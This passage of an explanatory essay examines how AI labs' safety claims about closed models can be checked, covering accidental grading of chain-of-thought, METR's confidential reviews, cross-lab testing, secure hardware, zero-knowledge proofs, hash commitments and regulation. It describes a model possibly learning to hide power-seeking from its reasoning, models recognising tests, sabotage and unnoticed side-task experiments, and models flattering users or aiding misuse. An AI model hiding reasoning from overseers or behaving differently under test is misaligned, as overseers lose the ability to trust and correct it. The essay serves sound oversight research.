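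### When a lab is honestly wrong about its own training

Even an honest lab can be wrong about its closed model, because it may not know what happened in its own training. Anthropic's policy is to hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that reward it, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which the company had already released.

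Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) describes this as one of three incidents. With Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear internally about whether it wanted to avoid training against the CoT at all. A separate error, near the end of training, exposed reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's episodes. Anthropic reported that error in the Opus 4.6 system card. Readers of the card would naturally have assumed it was the only one, but another error, then unreported, had affected the same model.

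No outsider could have corrected them. The error had no obvious effect on Claude's public behaviour, and Anthropic itself does not know whether it significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. Legal penalties for false statements discourage a lab from inventing facts, but they do nothing about a bug the lab hasn't noticed.

Redwood Research argues that the larger error should have been easy to find, and estimates that noticing it in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken someone a few hours. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them 99.98% of the time. Whoever read the sample would still have to know that visible reasoning was a fault. The smaller error would have been much harder to catch, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100 would miss it about 99% of the time.

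A lab's statement that something did not happen is only as reliable as its checks. Suppose that 20 of every 100 training runs contain a particular error and the lab's checks find 12 of them. Even an honest lab would report no error in the other 88 runs and be wrong about eight of them, or 9%. Readers can't calculate this rate for any real lab because they don't know how many errors its checks miss.

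A lab's admission of an error is more reliable, since labs have little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes. Redwood Research praises Anthropic for disclosing the incidents and cautions against treating them as typical of its safety work, because the company's case for the model's safety did not depend much on readable reasoning. But Anthropic notes in the risk report, at the end of the paragraph about the affected models, that it has removed some content to protect intellectual property. Readers can't tell whether that content would have changed their view of the error.

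OpenAI found a similar mistake in its own training when it built a system to detect such mistakes and ran it on past training runs. It concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, based on a draft that OpenAI shared and then expanded in response to criticism. According to the review, the conclusion is very reasonable if readers assume that OpenAI's undisclosed evidence is favourable, somewhat weaker if they ignore anything OpenAI states without evidence, and not at all convincing if they suspect the company of reporting selectively.

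Much of the remaining doubt exists because OpenAI left out the scale of its reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. Even a weak pressure on the model's reasoning could have a large effect if the training run was long enough. Redwood Research describes a scenario that would fit all the published evidence, in which the model occasionally wrote about seeking power, received lower rewards for it, and learned to stop mentioning it. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

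## How can a claim be checked without publishing what it rests on?

A lab that won't publish its evidence can still show it to outsiders who agree to keep it confidential. It can also use secure hardware or cryptography to prove a result about a model without revealing the model's weights. Labs have tried only some of these methods on their best models.

| Method | What it can establish | Who learns the secret | Main cost | Used on a leading closed model? |
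| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential outside review | Whether the lab's private evidence supports its claims | The reviewers | Weeks of expert time | Yes |
| Testing by a rival lab | How the model behaves | Nobody, but a rival gets to probe the model | Staff time at both labs | Yes |
| Secure hardware | That certain weights got a certain score on a certain test | Nobody, if the hardware is sound | A small slowdown | Not in any well-known case |
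| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without relying on a chip | Nobody, though the architecture may leak | About 70 to 95 times the normal computing | Not publicly |
| Hash commitment | That a document hasn't changed since a certain date | The auditor who later reads it | Almost nothing | Yes, for reports of software flaws |

### Confidential review

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, the full text, an internal critique and samples of test data. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers then asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had never directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.

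The checklist uncovered a mistake that no experiment on a proxy could have revealed. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but it couldn't verify everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had completed only one interview by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown between models. Those estimates were among the few redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions.

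A similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. It thought publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one could have been published with little downside.

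Anthropic also privately gave METR information that wasn't in the report. It said an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it put less weight on Anthropic's alignment tests because the model may recognise them as tests.

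Even a confidential review can reveal some of the information it is meant to protect. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities. METR, which reviewed the argument, knew about the changes in scale and training, and replied that they might be too large for the older model's behaviour to offer much assurance. Before publication, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about these changes, but a rival can still infer from the published review that they weren't trivial.

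### A verdict without most of its evidence

A much larger review in autumn 2026 left readers with less to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, included about fifteen interviews, and involved no fee.

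METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

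The published benchmark analysis gives a rate of progress 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader can't rule out from this analysis alone that progress has barely accelerated. The case for "about twice" therefore depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

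The review did let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording wasn't false, but many readers would have imagined a lower number, and only someone with both versions could have pointed this out. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly already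 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Who controls the reviewers?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

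METR's published disagreements are some evidence against the charge that it simply approves what it is shown. In May 2026, it wrote that a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026). METR also accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and free use of their models. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn review and METR had no power to compel it.

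The terms also vary widely between reviews. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an interface, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it didn't change the conclusions. By contrast, for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), four companies gave METR their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning.

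In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as an alternative to publishing dangerous or commercially sensitive evidence. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove the evidence for an unfavorable conclusion, however, as the November assessment showed.

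### Labs testing each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab gave the other temporary access with relaxed safety filters, so the testers could examine the underlying model more directly than a customer could.

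Neither lab found serious misalignment, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, but the other three were more willing to help with misuse, such as drug synthesis. The Claude models were more cautious, though they often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

A rival lab has the skill to find faults in a model and a commercial reason to look for them. But because it is a competitor, it is also the last organisation a lab would show its training data to. Cross-testing can therefore check how often a closed model misbehaves, but not why. It also depends on goodwill between the labs. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after their joint tests in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

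### Secure hardware

Some server chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't normally read. To verify a score, the lab would load its encrypted weights and the evaluator would load the test. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program, and the program takes one of the weights. After the test, the hardware signs both fingerprints and the score with a secret key built in by the manufacturer, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. The evaluator never sees the weights, and the questions can be kept from the lab so that it can't train on them.

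Zhu and colleagues benchmarked Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that the slowdown was a few per cent for most language-model queries and close to zero for the largest model they tried, which had 70 billion weights.

The weak point is that the lab usually owns the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from Intel and AMD secure hardware using physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000. A lab that did this could sign any score it liked. An evaluator could reduce the risk by running the test in a data centre that neither side controls, if the lab would let its weights go there.

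### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The lab first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that binds the lab to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test and produces a proof that those weights gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

Checking is much cheaper than repeating the work. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows the basic idea. Suppose a lab claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r and checks whether

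A(Br) = Cr

For n = 4,096, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for multiplying A by B. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, the chance that a wrong C passes is at most 1/p. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks that also hide the tables.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) showed that a developer could prove a model's benchmark score without revealing the weights, but only for small models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. A preprint cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports 150 seconds per token for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a single processor core.

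The computing overhead fell sharply in November, when Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it handles 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick uses about 17 billion of them for each token, so a model that uses more per token would probably be slower to prove.

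At that speed, a lab could afford to prove a safety score, though proving every reply to every customer would be far too expensive. A hypothetical benchmark with 500 problems and 20,000 tokens per answer comes to 10 million tokens, which would take about 25 hours on one H100 and cost about $63 at the $2.50 per hour assumed earlier for Gemma.

The published speed is for Maverick, so outsiders don't know how long a proof would take for Claude. Proofs may also leak information about a model's architecture, which labs keep secret too. The verifier usually has to know which calculations the proof covers, and these depend on the architecture.

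### What a proved score leaves open

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation took place, but not that the test was good. If a lab proves that its model blackmailed nobody in 1,000 scenarios, readers know only that certain weights gave certain answers to certain prompts. The proof would still be valid if the model had recognised every scenario as a test, or if the automated grader had missed half the threats.

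A lab could also prove the score of a well-behaved model and sell a different one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a remedy in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. If the commitment matched the one in the safety test, customers would know they were using the tested weights. Even checking a few replies at random would make a swap risky.

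In principle, a proof could cover Anthropic's measurements of how often Opus 4.6 showed signs of suspecting a test, but Anthropic would have to commit to the verbalizer and the grader as well as the model. Proving that faulty data caused the language switching would be much harder, because the proof would have to cover a training run as well as the model's replies.

### Committing to a plan in advance

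A lab can show that it didn't change its plan or its results afterwards by publishing a hash. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string, and changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string. The procedure has five steps:

1. The lab writes a document m that lists the models, prompts, number of samples, grading rules and the result that would count as a failure.
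2. It picks a long random number r.
3. It publishes c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function, in a dated place that it can't edit.
4. It runs the test.
5. It gives r and m to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks that it equals c.

Without the random number, outsiders could guess the contents of a simple document. If the document were only a whole-number percentage, for example, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, a lab would need around 2^128 attempts to prepare two documents with the same hash so that it could later swap one for the other.

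In April 2026 Anthropic published hashes of its reports on software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found and developers hadn't yet fixed. The hashes let Anthropic show later what it knew at the time, without helping attackers in the meantime.

A hash doesn't stop a lab from choosing which of its committed test plans to reveal. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. The lab commits to 20 test plans, runs them all and reveals only one that the model passed. The hash of that plan would still match when an auditor checked it. If the tests are independent, the lab's chance of having at least one pass to reveal is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

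If a lab made 20 commitments and opened only one, numbering them in a public register would let readers see that the other 19 had never been opened. The lab could still run a test privately and write its "plan" afterwards. An auditor would need the lab's computing logs to catch that, and those are more sensitive than the plan. Choosing which findings to replicate raises the same problem, and a rule for choosing them helps only if an outsider can see the full list.

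### What the law requires

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it permits. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably cover an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's first answer about training pressure. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

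The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a regulator more of the evidence. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. They also publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but may leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would undermine their safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering its requests for information with incorrect or misleading information.

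SB 53 only requires a developer to keep its unredacted text, so an official would normally need a reason to ask for it, whereas under the code the AI Office receives it without asking. But both sets of rules mainly cover frameworks and risk reports, so a proxy paper about a training method might never reach either regulator. California's ban on misleading statements would still apply if the paper discussed catastrophic risk.

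Neither regime has yet led to a well-known penalty for a redaction or a misleading safety claim. The US Federal Trade Commission's demands for safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic are based on older consumer protection law.

### Writing a proxy paper that readers can check

Most proxy papers will never get an eleven-week review or a cryptographic proof, so readers depend on what the lab reports in them. The lab should state which model produced each result and list the known differences between the closed and open experiments, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they explained that they had replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method. Without that list, readers can't tell whether a result that fails on the proxy casts doubt on the original claim or only shows that the open experiment was a poor copy of the closed one.

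The lab should also run its released code from scratch on a clean machine. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers and found persistent gaps in code, settings and documentation. Conference badges for sharing materials often showed that the files existed, but didn't reliably mean that they ran.

Transcripts let readers check the grading. A lab can publish all of the proxy's transcripts, but rivals could use those from the closed model as training data, especially if they include its reasoning. As a compromise, the lab could publish a hash of each closed-model transcript and let an outsider choose which transcripts it must disclose. If 5% of 1,000 transcripts contradicted the lab's account, an outsider who picked 60 at random would have less than a 5% chance of missing all the contradictory ones.

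Each detail a lab adds to support a claim can give rivals another clue, but the lab can prevent some of this leakage by using the same wording for everything it withholds. In the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which contains Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the company repeatedly describes information about its training data as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Because it uses the same sentence for the amount of data, the public datasets and the sources of synthetic data, outsiders can't tell which of these it most wants to protect. Stanford gave no credit for such answers, which lowered Anthropic's transparency score.

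Uniform wording works only if the lab decides which fields to withhold without looking at their contents. Suppose it prints "same as the proxy" when the closed model used the same learning rate and "withheld" when it didn't. Rivals could then infer from "withheld" that the rates differed. If the lab withholds the closed model's learning rate in every paper, the word reveals nothing about the rate. Similarly, a policy of always withholding the training algorithm would have given no support to a reader's suspicion that Claude's natural language autoencoders were trained with a secret alternative to GRPO.

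The objection is stronger for the list of differences between the closed model and the proxy, since a useful list has to reveal something. Labs can reveal less by naming the kind of difference and leaving out the amount. For example, if a lab discloses that it used reinforcement learning on the closed model and direct preference optimisation on the proxy, rivals learn almost nothing, because nearly every lab uses reinforcement learning. They would learn something about the lab's budget if it added that the closed run had 40 times as many steps.

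Sometimes readers need a figure that the lab has withheld, such as the scale of reinforcement learning that OpenAI left out of its study of accidentally graded reasoning. OpenAI could give that figure to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement that lets the reviewer publish whether the company's conclusion still holds.
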